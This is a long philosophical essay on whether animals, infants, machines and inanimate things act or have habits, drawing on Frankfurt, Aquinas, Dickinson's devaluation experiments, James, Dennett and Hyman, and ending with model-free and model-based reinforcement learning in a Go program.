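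These experiments make it more plausible that spiders act, but less certain that they have no intentions, which was one of Frankfurt's premises. He could use a simpler animal as his example. Or he could distinguish an intention that forms part of a plan from a representation that merely guides a movement, and say that most spiders have only the second. In either case, someone who accepts the capacity condition on Aristotle's undemanding account of deliberation may have to admit that a few spiders act in the strict sense.

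### Instinct as a principle, and facts as reasons

Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, thinks that animals act whether or not they can deliberate. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), she argues that an action must come from the creature as a whole and express its own principles, and that an animal's instincts are its principles. The wasp sees the cricket as something to drag home, and this instinct does for her what a maxim does for a person. Korsgaard thinks instinct is compatible with intelligence, since an intelligent animal can extend what its instincts lead it to do by learning from experience. But only people can stand back from an instinct and ask whether to follow it. They therefore have to choose their principles, which makes them responsible for their actions in a way that other animals are not.

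This abandons the capacity condition but keeps much of its appeal. It also makes the wasp's loop less damaging, because a wasp that follows her own principle where it works badly is still following it. The pot plant may be a difficulty, since turning towards the light also expresses a plant's nature. Korsgaard can answer that the wasp responds to what she perceives, and the plant perceives nothing.

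Hans-Johann Glock goes further in *Agency, Intelligence and Reasons in Animals* (2019). He argues that higher animals can act intentionally and for reasons, against the tradition that animals can merely behave because they lack language. His argument relies on the view that reasons are facts about the world and not states of mind. If a dog digs under a bush because it has noticed a bone there, its reason for digging is the fact that the bone is there. The dog does not have to reflect on that reason, any more than the woman does when she runs for the last bus.

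Whether the dog acts for a reason depends on what it means to *take* a consideration to favour an action. In one sense the dog does this, because it digs where it smells the bone and stops if it finds nothing. But if the agent must also be able to judge that the smell was a poor reason to dig, the dog probably fails. Philosophers such as John McDowell hold that a rational being responds to reasons *as* reasons, which is more than Glock requires of the dog. Still, Glock is right to treat reflecting on one's reasons as a further ability, since people often act well without using it.

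### A lesser kind of agent

Defenders of the strict view do best to accept nearly all of this. Wasps guide their movements, cows may settle where to walk, and dogs respond to facts. These animals are therefore agents of a lesser kind, and they act in what Müller calls Aristotle's broad sense. But an agent acts in the strict sense only if we can sensibly ask her to justify what she did. Steward herself allows that we do not demand justifications or excuses from animals. She says that we can train a dog but arguably cannot get it to see that there are better ways for it to do things. However, she attributes this to a lack of understanding rather than of agency.

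If both sides agree about what animals can do, they may only be disagreeing about the word "act". In "Verbal Disputes" (2011), David Chalmers proposed testing for this by banning the word and seeing whether the two sides still disagree. Without "act", both can say that the cow controls its legs and cannot justify where it goes, so that part of the dispute seems to be verbal. Steward suspects something similar in arguments about whether animals are *rational*, since some people mean a set of powers that comes in degrees and others mean a whole form of life.

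The two sides still disagree about human beings. Frankfurt thinks that a woman raising her arm differs from a woman whose arm someone lifts in the same way that the two spiders differ. Boyle thinks that her rationality transforms even the powers she seems to share with animals. These views conflict even when they are stated without the word "act".

The practical disagreement may also remain. Steward argues that if animals are agents, we have a duty not to interfere unduly with how they live, in addition to the duty not to cause them pain. Someone who grants animals only the lesser kind of agency still has to say whether it is enough to create this duty.

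### Infants

The strict view is easier to accept about spiders than about babies. In experiments that Carolyn Rovee-Collier began in the 1960s, a ribbon connected a baby's ankle to a mobile hanging over the cot. Babies about three months old soon kicked much more often when their kicks made the mobile move. Unlike the spider in Frankfurt's example, whose legs are moved by strings, the baby pulls the ribbon herself. But a baby of three months cannot deliberate, so the capacity condition implies that she is merely behaving.

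Aristotle accepted this result when he wrote that we do not speak of a child as acting. Most parents would find it hard to believe, since a father can easily tell whether his ten-month-old daughter pushed her bowl off the table or whether her arm knocked it as he lifted her up.

A defender might try to include babies by appealing to the Aristotelian idea, which Steward discusses, that rationality is part of what it is to be human, even though some individual humans lack it. A baby would then act because she belongs to a kind whose members normally come to deliberate. But the capacity condition requires a being that is *able* to deliberate, and she isn't able to yet. The proposal also fails to connect her reaching with deliberation. Parks already had the ability to deliberate, and this did not make his drive an action, so it would be strange if an ability the baby has not yet acquired made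 her reaching one.

It is more plausible that babies act in the lesser sense and gradually come to act in the strict one. The boundary would be vague, but so is the boundary between childhood and adulthood. If the defender accepts this, he can no longer dismiss the lesser sense as a loose way of talking about animals, because it also best describes what his own daughter is doing with her bowl.

Children also have to learn to deliberate. Aristotle says that people deliberate about what is in their own power. Before a girl can consider whether to reach for the spoon or the cup, she needs some idea that she can reach, and she presumably gets it by reaching. A defender can allow this and say that she learns from actions in the lesser sense. But then she acts in the lesser sense first, and learning to deliberate changes how she can use a power to act that she already had.

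## The rat at the lever: what "habit" means for a trained animal

People say a carthorse walks its usual round from habit, just as they say the woman drives home from habit. Thomas Aquinas thought the word applies to the horse only by extension.

In the *Summa Theologiae* (I-II, question 50, article 3), Aquinas asks whether there can be habits in the sensitive powers, such as perception and appetite, which people share with other animals. One objection is that animals have no habits because they have no will, and will is part of the definition of habit. Aquinas accepts most of this. In his view, an animal left to itself follows natural instinct, which directs it to one thing, but people can train it by "a sort of custom" to behave in different ways. He quotes Augustine's remark that fear of pain can keep wild beasts from their keenest pleasures, and that we call them tame once this has become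 a custom. To that extent, Aquinas thinks, animals have habits. But he denies that they have habits in the strict sense, because a habit seems to him to involve a "power of using or of refraining", which animals lack.

The argument depends on Aquinas's view that a thing needs habits only if it can develop in more than one way, which the University of Notre Dame's *Treatise on Habits* explains in its notes. A stone can only fall, so it needs no habit of falling. Human appetite can go various ways because reason can direct it, so a person can become temperate or greedy. Aquinas thinks a dog's appetite goes only one way until a trainer intervenes.

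"Using" is also a technical term here. The blog post *Habitude VI* (2025) describes it as an act of will that applies a thing to some operation, as a rider applies a horse to riding. The post suggests that a tame animal gets its quasi-habit through someone else's will. The trainer picks one of the things the dog might do, and the dog becomes disposed to do it. The dog's tameness counts as a habit only because it is connected with the trainer's reason.

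Some of Fabre's wasps changed their routine, and jumping spiders choose between routes, so it is hard to maintain that instinct directs an untrained animal to one thing. Animals also acquire routines without trainers, as when a fox learns which night people put their bins out. *Habitude VI* suggests that Aquinas was thinking mainly about virtues and did not fully work out the question about animals. It proposes treating habit in Aristotle's looser sense as a genus, with rational habits as its main species. The fox's routine could then be a real habit of another kind.

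Aquinas's remark about refraining is harder to dismiss. A dog that leaves the roast alone refrains in one sense, but Aquinas would deny that it can follow its training or set it aside as it judges best. We can investigate this by changing what the dog's trained behaviour is good for and seeing whether the behaviour changes too.

### The devaluation test

A hungry rat presses a lever, a food pellet drops into a tray, and the rat eats it. After some practice the rat presses steadily. It may be pressing to get pellets, or the pellets may have strengthened a link between the lever and the movement, so that the lever now sets off the press. In the second case, the pellets mattered during training, but the rat's pressing no longer depends on what it will bring. Both explanations predict steady pressing, so we cannot tell which is right by watching the rat press.

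Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, separated them in three steps. They first trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food, and also gave them a second kind whether they pressed or not. They then gave each rat an aversion to one of the foods, either the earned food (the experimental group) or the free food (the control group). According to Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, the rats had earned sucrose pellets, and the experimenters paired eating them with an injection of lithium chloride, which made the rats ill. Finally, the rats had access to the lever again, but pressing it produced no food.

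Withholding the food was essential to the test because it made the rats rely on what they already knew. If pellets had arrived, a rat could have pressed once, tasted something disgusting and learned on the spot to stop.

Rats with an aversion to the food they had earned pressed less than rats with an aversion to the free food. General sickness cannot explain this, because both groups had been ill and a later test confirmed that their aversions were about equally strong. No rat had ever pressed the lever and received a pellet it disliked. The natural explanation is that the rats had separately learned that pressing brings this food and that this food is now nasty, and combined the two.

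In 1982 Adams reported that, with enough practice, rats could keep pressing a lever even after being given an aversion to the food it had delivered. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after the aversion treatment, but those that had earned 500 pressed about as much as rats whose food was still good. Researchers usually conclude that the lever now triggered the press directly, regardless of what the press would bring, which is what "habit" means in these experiments.

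The reward schedule, as well as practice, affects whether lever pressing becomes a habit. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, note that rats become less sensitive to the food's value when a press earns food only after an interval has passed than when food is given for a certain number of presses. Dickinson's explanation is that rats rewarded for the number of presses keep experiencing that more pressing brings more food. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports that rats given alcohol for a certain number of presses were still sensitive to its value after at least 100 sessions. Habits can also form quickly. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, each trial began when the lever slid into the cage. The 13 rats were sensitive to the food's value after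 one session but lost this sensitivity within six.

### A belief and a desire

Dickinson came to use two marks to identify a goal-directed action. The first is sensitivity to the outcome's value, which the 1981 experiment tested, and the second is sensitivity to whether the response produces the outcome. A rat shows the second if it presses less once pellets arrive just as often without pressing, or once pressing stops them from arriving. In "The Intentionality of Animal Action" (1990), Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson connected the first mark with desire and the second with belief.

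The second mark is needed because behaviour can look purposeful without meeting it. In a 1986 experiment, Wayne Hershberger put chicks in a runway where a food bowl moved away from an approaching chick at twice the chick's speed, but came towards a chick that walked away. The chicks kept chasing the bowl. They obviously wanted the food, but they ran towards it whether or not that helped them get it.

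A rat that shows both marks comes close to fitting Davidson's description of acting for a reason, since it wants the pellet and in some sense registers that pressing is a way to get it. Whether it has a belief is more controversial. Psychologists have built theories of goal-directed behaviour out of associations between responses, outcomes and their values, and a defender of the strict view of action can say that the rat has only these associations. But an association that represents what pressing leads to, and that changes when the facts change, does much of what we expect a belief to do.

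### Two uses of the word

Dickinson set out the theory behind these tests in a 1985 paper, "Actions and Habits". Psychologists still use the contrast between the two. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* describes actions as depending on knowledge of what they lead to, whereas habits persist regardless of the outcome's current value.

For the psychologists, a response that qualifies as a habit has failed the test for an action. Philosophers like Pollard, by contrast, count the driver's habitual turn as something she does, and ask how it can be an action when she does not deliberate about it.

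An imagined devaluation test for the woman shows how much the two uses differ. Her husband rings at lunchtime to say that a pipe has burst and they will spend the night at his sister's. If she still turns left at the church and drives home, the turn was a habit in the experimental sense. If she drives straight to his sister's, the test classifies her usual left turn as goal-directed, even though she has made it over a thousand times without thinking. In the strict sense, she has a habit of turning left in both cases, and she is acting when she follows it on ordinary evenings.

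Refraining also plays almost opposite roles in the two senses of "habit." Aquinas held that animals do not properly have habits, because they lack the power to refrain. Psychologists say that the rat has a habit because it keeps pressing the lever after the food has become worthless to it. The rat that had earned 500 pellets is therefore a standard example of habit in the experimental sense but a poor one in Aquinas's strict sense.

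A rat that fails Dickinson's test still has to find the lever and push it down, and it seems to guide these movements in Frankfurt's sense, as the digger wasp guides hers. Failing the test therefore does not mean that the pressing merely happens to the rat. Dickinson's "goal-directed action" requires more than guidance, but it may require less than action in the strict sense.

### Does the rat deliberate?

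The 1981 test does not require deliberation, because the rat has only one lever and can pass by pressing it less. It needs to connect the lever with the food and the food with its present value, but it need not compare options. In experiments from the 1990s, Robert Rescorla gave rats two responses, pressing a lever and pulling a chain, which earned different foods. After he paired one food with illness, the rats performed the response that had earned it less often. This involves a choice, but a rat could make it because one response had become less attractive, without comparing the two.

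Balleine and colleagues found a limit on what rats work out from a single illness. They taught 16 thirsty rats to make two responses in a fixed order, for example pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get a sugar solution. They made half the rats ill straight after a session with the sugar, and the other half six hours later, which was too late to give them an aversion. The next day, with no sugar available, the rats made ill straight away made the second response less often than the others, but the first just as often. In a further experiment, rats that had tasted the sugar again after the illness also made the first response less often.

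Someone who works back from an end to a first step, like Aristotle's doctor, gives up the first step when she gives up the end. The rats seem not to have given up the first step until they had tasted the sugar again. Balleine and colleagues explain that the response nearest the food can be influenced more directly, while the earlier one depends on how good the sugar has been in the rat's own experience. The rat had not yet learned from the illness alone that the sugar was nasty.

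People can be much the same. Dickinson has described eating watermelon one night and then drinking too much wine. When he later went back for more watermelon, he discovered only on tasting it that it now disgusted him. But a woman who reads that the local oysters are contaminated can cancel her order without having tasted a bad one, because she can treat what she has read as a reason.

Rats in mazes give better evidence of something like deliberation. Edward Tolman described in the 1930s how they stop at a fork and look one way and then the other. In 2007 Adam Johnson and David Redish recorded from brain cells that normally become active when a rat is in a particular place. While a rat paused at a fork, the cells for places ahead became active, sometimes along one arm and then along the other. Rats also pause less as a route becomes routine. If the rat is considering where each arm leads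 before choosing one, it comes close to meeting Aristotle's undemanding account of deliberation. But the recordings do not show that the rat takes anything to count for or against choosing an arm, which acting for a reason in the strict sense requires.

Whether or not rats can deliberate, the capacity condition alone puts both rats in the same class, and so misses the difference that the devaluation test reveals. If rats can deliberate, the rat that had earned 500 pellets was still a deliberator, and it could act from habit just as the woman does. If they cannot, the rat that had earned 100 pellets was merely behaving too, although it adjusted its pressing to what the pressing was for. A defender can say that the connection condition should capture this difference, but only if rats can deliberate. Otherwise the defender needs a separate account of why one rat's behaviour is so much more like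 action than the other's.

### Stale popcorn and five failed experiments

In 2011 David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues tried something like the devaluation test on cinema-goers, giving some of them fresh popcorn and others week-old popcorn. People with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate about as much stale popcorn as fresh, even though they did not like the stale popcorn. De Wit and colleagues report that the strength of this habit predicted how much stale popcorn people ate in the cinema but not in a meeting room, which suggests that the surroundings were prompting them to eat. In a second experiment, making people eat with the hand they did not usually use disrupted the habit.

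The popcorn eaters show that a habit in the experimental sense can also be something a person does. They were not in a trance, and any of them could have put the box down if a friend had remarked on the smell. But they already had these habits when they came to the cinema, so the study could not show that practice had produced them. To show that, experimenters have to train the habits themselves, as Adams did with his rats.

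In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues seemed to have trained a habit in people. They had 31 people press keys for snacks while lying in a brain scanner, then let each person eat one of the snacks until it was no longer appealing. People who had trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, while those who had trained for three days kept pressing.

De Wit and colleagues tried five times between 2011 and 2016 to produce habits through extra training, and failed each time. In the first experiment, 74 Cambridge students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild shocks to their wrists. Some had two practice trials for each signal and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students so. On average, pressing for that wrist fell by 74 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for the other, and longer practice made no reliable difference. A second experiment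 with 72 people used unpleasant noises instead of shocks. The group with the most practice, 96 trials for each signal, was no less flexible than the group with the least, which had four. In the third experiment, 43 people earned imaginary coins, some of which then lost their value in a "stock market crash". They adjusted equally well whether they had seen a signal 32 or 160 times.

The last two experiments followed Tricomi's procedure closely, but without the scanner. In New York, people who trained for three days made 8,642 presses on average, compared with 1,897 for those who trained for one day. In Amsterdam the figures were 11,407 and 2,105. In both places, people pressed less for the snack they had eaten their fill of, and longer training did not reduce this effect.

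The five experiments are not clear evidence that reason protects people from becoming like overtrained rats, since in three of them people could choose between two responses. De Wit and colleagues cite evidence that rats offered such a choice during training also remain sensitive to the outcome's value, even after extensive practice. They add that longer training might still have produced habits in people, and that the stress of the scanner may have helped to produce habits in Tricomi's study.

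*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) points out that a person who keeps pressing for a devalued snack may have a good reason, such as wanting to take it home for later, believing that a high score will please the experimenter, or being bored. The researchers therefore replaced food with money and devalued one outcome by making it a financial loss. Most of the 107 students in the main analysis stopped pressing for that outcome, and they were no more likely to persist after three days of training than after one. Those who persisted were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. The researchers also reanalysed data from two earlier studies that had suggested habits might form in a single day, and found that people had persisted more when the procedure had done less to put them off the food.

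*Kicking the habit* (2018) raises a similar doubt about an earlier test. It found that people knew enough about the outcomes for that knowledge to have guided responses that looked habitual. A woman who presses for chocolate because she wants it on the train home is acting for a reason by Anscombe's standard, and could say so if asked. But the experimenter sees only that she keeps pressing, as an overtrained rat does. The test shows that the supposed loss of value did not change what she did, and cannot by itself show why.

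Dickinson's other mark has been no easier to apply to people. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which responding comes to prevent the reward. The test did not reveal the habits the researchers were looking for. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports more positive results from a game that people played on their phones in everyday life. Longer training made players less sensitive to the outcome's value, though the more engaged players were more likely to remain goal-directed.

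Habits are easier to find in how quickly people respond. *The neural basis of habit formation measured in goal-directed response switching* reports that training slowed people down when they had to break an established response under time pressure, and argues that this delay is a better measure of habit than what people finally choose. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, Oh and Collins (2025) had people steer a figure through a small maze by pressing keys, then swapped some of the keys. In the final test, the figure's colour determined whether the old or new rule applied, and people could correct themselves within three seconds. Those who had practised the old rule 600 times rather than 200 showed a stronger pull towards it, but mainly in responses made in the first second and a half, and the difference had largely disappeared by the last second.

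These tests may not all measure the same thing. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) trained people for six days and then tested them under time pressure. One group had to withhold responses whose outcome had lost its value, and another had to switch to new responses. The two tests gave different results, although the training had been the same. Withholding a response and switching to a new one may be different abilities, and a habit might interfere with one more than the other.

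The people in Oh and Collins's experiment often began by following the old rule and then corrected themselves. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) give an everyday example of this. A professor heads for the door he has used for years, although he knows it is closed for renovation, then realises his mistake and turns towards another. His walk to the closed door is a habit in the experimental sense, because he makes it when it can no longer get him inside. It is also a habit in the strict sense, since he abandons the route as soon as he remembers why he should.

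## The thermostat and the worn lock: "habits" in machines and things

A man lending his car to a friend warns her that it has a habit of stalling on cold mornings. He means that she should expect it to stall often then, without implying that the car could keep going if it tried. Aquinas held that even a trained dog has no habits in the strict sense, because it lacks the power to use its training or refrain from doing so. The car seems even further from having that power.

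The car may also fail a much weaker requirement. Egger (2022), in *The Birth of Habits*, starts from Aristotle's remark in the *Rhetoric* that people do by habit whatever they do because they have done it many times. If the car stalls because of a cracked ignition lead, it would have stalled on the first cold morning after the lead cracked, and its earlier stalls don't make it more likely to stall today. In that case, "habit" just means "tendency". But repeated use does change some objects, and philosophers have disagreed about whether the result is a habit.

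### The stone and the lock

In Book 2 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that people acquire virtues of character by habit and do not have them by nature, because habit cannot reverse what a thing does naturally. A stone naturally moves downwards, and nobody could train it to move upwards, even by throwing it into the air ten thousand times, or train fire to move downwards. People, by contrast, are naturally able to become either brave or cowardly, and what they practise determines which they become.

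Francis Bacon, in *Aristotle's Precepts*, thought the stone was a badly chosen example. He accepted that practice makes no difference where nature allows no variation, but said that nature often allows some. A tight glove goes on more easily with use, and a wand that someone keeps bending ends up curved differently from how it grew.

Aristotle said only that a stone cannot acquire a habit *contrary* to its nature. The French philosopher Félix Ravaisson built on this in *De l'habitude* (1838), arguing that inorganic things cannot have habits at all. He defined habit as a disposition towards a change, produced in a being by the continuation or repetition of that same change. A body thrown a hundred times in the same direction and at the same speed is no readier to move that way than before. He reasoned that when inorganic things change, they pass at once from what they could be to what they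 are, and no lasting power remains. He also thought that a uniform lump of matter is not a single being to which a habit could belong. In his view, habit begins with life, and even plants have little of it, though wild ones do yield to cultivation.

William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), took nearly the opposite view, calling the philosophy of habit "a chapter in physics rather than in physiology or psychology". He thought that the habits of an elementary particle cannot change, because nothing inside it can be rearranged, but that those of a compound body can if the body is *plastic*, by which he meant that an influence can alter its structure, but only gradually. Iron takes time to become magnetic, and plaster takes time to set, because the material resists the change. This contradicts Ravaisson's claim that inorganic changes happen at once.

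James borrowed his everyday examples from another French writer, Léon Dumont. A lock works better after some use, because at first the key has to overcome roughness in the mechanism. Paper folds more easily along an old crease, and water returns to the channel it has already cut. In each case, repeating the effect takes less outside force. James thought nervous tissue has the same property to an extraordinary degree, so that a current leaves a path that the next one follows more easily.

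Aristotle's stone is not really a counterexample to this. Throwing it upwards does not change its structure, so James would not expect it to acquire a habit. If a river rolled the same stone along its bed for a century, the rolling would wear it round, and the stone would then roll more easily.

The lock is a greater difficulty for Ravaisson, since it seems to fit his own definition of habit. He can reply with what he calls the double law of habit. Changes that come to a living being from outside affect it less and less, while changes it begins itself become more its own, and it tends to repeat them. Someone who moves next to a railway stops noticing the trains, and someone who has got up at six for years starts waking at six without an alarm. Wear has made the lock easier to turn without giving it any tendency to turn. Such ease without inclination is closer to a skill in Douskos's distinction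 between skill and habit.

Dumont's stream is a better example on this point, since the water runs down its old channel without anyone's help. But it is hard to say what has the habit, because this morning's rain has never flowed there before, and the channel, which was already there, isn't what flows. Ravaisson's demand for a single being that keeps the habit looks more reasonable here than for the lock.

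### Metaphor or general term

Repetition has left both the worn lock and the woman who always drives home past the church with a lasting disposition, which the stalling car lacks. But the woman has learned to do something. Aristotle says that people become builders by building, and a builder can get better or worse at it by standards he understands. Wear also improves the lock at first and later ruins it, when other keys begin to open it, but these changes count as better or worse only in light of the owner's purposes.

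The woman can also avoid saying "Off we go" when the baby is asleep, whereas the lock cannot become stiffer when a burglar tries it. Her husband can sensibly criticise her for never stopping at the chemist's. People do swear at cars that stall, but they go to a mechanic to fix the problem because criticising the car would not help.

Rueda Garrido (2021) widens the difference further in *Habits, Identification and Forms of Life*, arguing that habits are free actions that express a way of life the person identifies with, and that she would give them up if she came to identify with another. He distinguishes them from reflexes, which are automatic. This account seems too demanding for a phrase the woman picked up from her father without noticing. A weaker distinction still holds, because unlike the lock, she can find out that she has the habit and decide whether to keep it.

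We can test whether "habit" is a metaphor when people apply it to things by asking, as Hyman does of other words in *Three Fallacies about Action*, whether the word's meaning already includes thought or intention. "Grind" means exactly the same whether a cook is grinding meat or a bird's gizzard is grinding seeds. But to murder is to kill wickedly or unlawfully, so anyone who calls a shark murderous is either speaking figuratively or confused.

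Whether a worn lock can literally have a habit depends on what "habit" means. If it means a disposition produced by repetition, the lock literally has one, just as a gizzard literally grinds. *Habitude VI* made a similar suggestion about animals. If having a habit also requires being able to follow or withhold it, only things with that ability literally have habits, and other uses of the word are metaphor or analogy. English speakers use the word in both ways, so we can't choose between the meanings by consulting a dictionary.

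James was making a serious claim about what locks and nerves have in common, so when discussing his physical principle it seems best to treat habit as a general term covering several kinds. The stalling car is then the figurative case, although people do talk about a car's habit of stalling and nobody says that a lock has a habit of turning smoothly. Classing the lock and the driver together doesn't show that the lock acts. Rust and rubies both get their colour from a metal, iron or chromium, but that doesn't make rust a gem. Something specific to the driver's kind of habit must make it a source of *actions*.

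### The thermostat's three beliefs

A simple thermostat contains a strip of two metals that expand at different rates. As the room cools, the strip bends until it closes a switch that lights the boiler. As the room warms, the strip bends back and opens the switch. The thermostat did not acquire this behavior through use, so it has no habit even in James's sense of an acquired one. Unlike the lock, however, it keeps the room near a set temperature, which tempts people to describe it as wanting something.

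In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) argued that ascribing beliefs, intentions and wants to a machine is "sometimes correct if done conservatively", and sometimes necessary to express what we know about its state. He allowed the thermostat three possible beliefs: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is all right.

Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reproduces the philosopher John Searle's response, that he admired McCarthy's courage. Searle treated the three beliefs as a comic exaggeration, but McCarthy was deliberately taking mental qualities one at a time and considering when it is useful to ascribe each of them. He preferred this method because defining a mind by most of the qualities of the human one would rule out present machines and end the discussion.

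Ascribing beliefs to a thermostat is hardly useful, because we know how the strip works. McCarthy chose the thermostat because the ascription is easy to check against a mechanism everyone understands. The method is more useful for a large computer program. An engineer may have the whole program but be unable to observe its state at a given moment, and simulating it might take far too long. Saying what the program "believes" may then be the shortest way to express what she knows. Ordinary people also describe machines this way. The instructions for one electric blanket warned that a control left on a draughty window sill would "think" the entire room was cold and overheat the bed.

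Daniel Dennett turned this practice into a theory. Taking the *intentional stance* towards a system means predicting its behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires and assuming it will act reasonably given them. The blog post *Language of Machines* (2007) notes that Dennett applies the stance to people, animals, a thermostat, a podium and a tree. It adds that people allow for error, for example by saying "According to the thermostat" before giving the temperature when they suspect the thermostat is broken.

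In "True Believers" (1981), Dennett answered the worry that the intentional stance shows nothing if it works even on a lectern. We could say a lectern wants to stay where it is, but this would not help us predict anything we couldn't already predict. The thermostat is only a slightly better candidate for having beliefs. Connected differently, the same device could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing about it makes its "beliefs" beliefs about heat. Dennett then imagined giving it an eye that could pick out people shivering, an ear so that someone could tell it how cold it was, and enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. Each addition makes it harder to connect the device to something else without reorganising it, and makes the claim that its states are about the room's temperature less arbitrary.

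Complexity also makes the stance harder to do without. We can use physics to predict how a metal strip will bend, but we could never calculate the movements of every particle in a person in time to predict what she will do. Dennett thought that someone who could do the calculation would still miss a real pattern. A woman who orders shares by telephone might instead have sent a letter or gone to the broker's office. These involve quite different movements, but they are all ways of buying the shares. For Dennett, a system that we can reliably predict by taking the stance really has beliefs, and there is no exact point between the thermostat and a person at which beliefs begin.

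On McCarthy's view, even a simple thermostat might seem to satisfy Davidson's account of acting for a reason. It "wants" the room to be warm enough, "believes" that it is too cold, and lights the boiler. If beliefs and desires are this easy to have, the account requires little. But the thermostat has only one aim and one way of pursuing it, so no consideration ever counts against lighting the boiler, and it has nothing to deliberate about. A defender of the capacity condition can therefore accept that the thermostat has the three beliefs McCarthy attributes to it and still deny that it acts.

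Some newer thermostats acquire something like habits. They record when people turn up the heating and, after a few weeks, start turning it up at those times themselves. Such a thermostat is much more like Aquinas's tame dog, whose routine comes from somebody else's will, than the worn lock is. If the family goes on holiday without changing the settings, the thermostat may keep heating an empty house every morning, rather like the rat that keeps pressing for food it no longer wants. But unlike the food, which once had value for the rat, the warmth never had any value for the thermostat, only for the family.

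### Acid as an agent

A few philosophers would say that the thermostat acts whether or not it believes anything. Alvarez and Hyman (1998), in *Agents and their Actions*, describe an agent as something that makes things happen, and an action as the causing of an event by an agent. By this standard, acid is an agent when it dissolves zinc, and so is the sun when it melts butter.

The oddness of this claim does not refute it. People speak of cleaning agents and say that oxygen rusts iron, and they don't seem to be speaking figuratively. Hyman also explains why the claim can sound wrong when it is true. If we hear that Paul has built a shed, we assume that he knew what he was doing, just as we assume that the Pope was wearing clothes if we hear that he walked across St Peter's Square. But clothing is no part of what "walk" means, and Hyman thinks that thought is no part of what "build" means,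 since wasps build nests. Similarly, we may hear an intention in "act" only because so many of the actions we talk about are intentional.

John Locke gave an old argument against inanimate agents. When one billiard ball strikes another, he said, it only passes on motion that it received from elsewhere, and loses as much as the other gains. He thought we get a clear idea of *producing* motion only from moving our own bodies at will. Hyman replies that the conservation of energy applies to human bodies too, so if it prevents the ball from acting, it also prevents us from acting, unless we can violate that law.

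Richard Taylor gave a different argument, that it makes no sense to say that it is *up to* the acid whether it dissolves the zinc. Alvarez and Hyman agree, but they think it follows only that the acid cannot choose whether to use its power. On their view, it still has the power and uses it. Steward would deny that it uses it. In The Philosophers' Magazine, she writes that inanimate things can manifest their powers but cannot *exert* them, and that we have borrowed the idea of action from animals to describe the livelier parts of inanimate nature. Her doubt about which substance is the active one in rusting also applies here, since a chemist could equally well describe the zinc as driving hydrogen out of the acid.

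Alvarez and Hyman can accept this, because they think nothing is purely an agent or purely a patient (the thing that undergoes the change). A boxer is an agent when he lands a punch and a patient when he takes one, and the zinc and the acid may each be both. But this reply makes it clearer that calling something an agent, in their sense, describes its role in a particular change and implies very little about what sort of thing it is.

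They do distinguish the acid from the man who drops the zinc into it. Both can cause events, but only the man can choose whether to do so, and choose for a reason. This distinction preserves much of the capacity condition. A defender of the condition could give up the word "action" and say that only a being able to deliberate can do things in the way the man does. Hyman doubts that restricting the word gains anything, though Müller's suggestion about responsibility for one's own character would be one reason to restrict it.

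The distinction is still too coarse for the other cases. Suppose a gust of wind throws a man against a shop window and the window breaks. Hyman counts a boulder's flattening a hut as an action, so he should presumably say that the man acts when he breaks the window. But this is something that happens to the man. A spider crossing the floor doesn't choose for reasons either, yet it is doing something in a sense that the man is not. *Causing Things and Doing Things* takes up roughly this distinction, which H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré drew almost in passing in *Causation in the Law*. Anyone who counts the acid as an agent needs some such distinction between causing a change and doing something, as well as the one between acting with and without a choice. Frankfurt's notion of guidance might supply it, since the spider controls its legs as it walks and the man does not control his movement.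 It is less clear whether the thermostat guides anything. It makes corrections as it goes, but so does the mechanism that adjusts a man's pupils, and Frankfurt did not count that as guidance by the man.

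## The Go program: stored responses and looking ahead

Unlike a thermostat, a program that plays Go has many options, with up to 361 points on the board to choose from at each turn. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built in 2017, could choose a move in two ways. It could play whatever move its training had made most probable, or it could first compute where various moves would lead, which looks much more like deliberation.

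AlphaGo Zero learned by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries different actions and receives a number, the *reward*, that measures how well it has done. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, contrasts this with *supervised learning*, in which a program that labels photographs receives the correct label after each attempt. Labelling a photograph does not affect which one comes next, whereas a move in a game changes the positions the player will face later. A program that plays a game therefore has to learn to make moves that bring no immediate reward but make later rewards possible. When a move leads to a position with a high value, one common method raises the value of that move, and later the value of the move before it.

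### Two ways to choose

Suppose a program steers a figure through a maze with a single fork. The left passage leads to a red room worth 5 points, and the right passage to a blue room worth 2. After practice, the program has stored a 5 for going left and a 2 for going right, so it goes left. It has no record of why going left is worth 5. A second program has learned a *model* of the maze, which represents where each passage leads and what each room is worth. At the fork it computes the result of each move, and it also goes left.

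Now an experimenter empties the red room and puts each figure straight into it, so that both programs register a reward of 0 there. Back at the fork, the first program has not gone left since the change, so it still has a 5 stored for going left and goes left again. If each trip moves the stored number halfway towards the reward received, the 5 falls to 2.5 and then to 1.25, and the program turns right only on the third trip. The second program has changed the entry for the red room in its model, so it computes 0 for left and 2 for right, and turns right on the first trip.

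Engineers call the first method *model-free* and the second *model-based*. *New Approaches to 3D Vision* quotes the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who had the second in mind when he imagined an organism that could try out alternatives on a "small scale model" of reality in its head.

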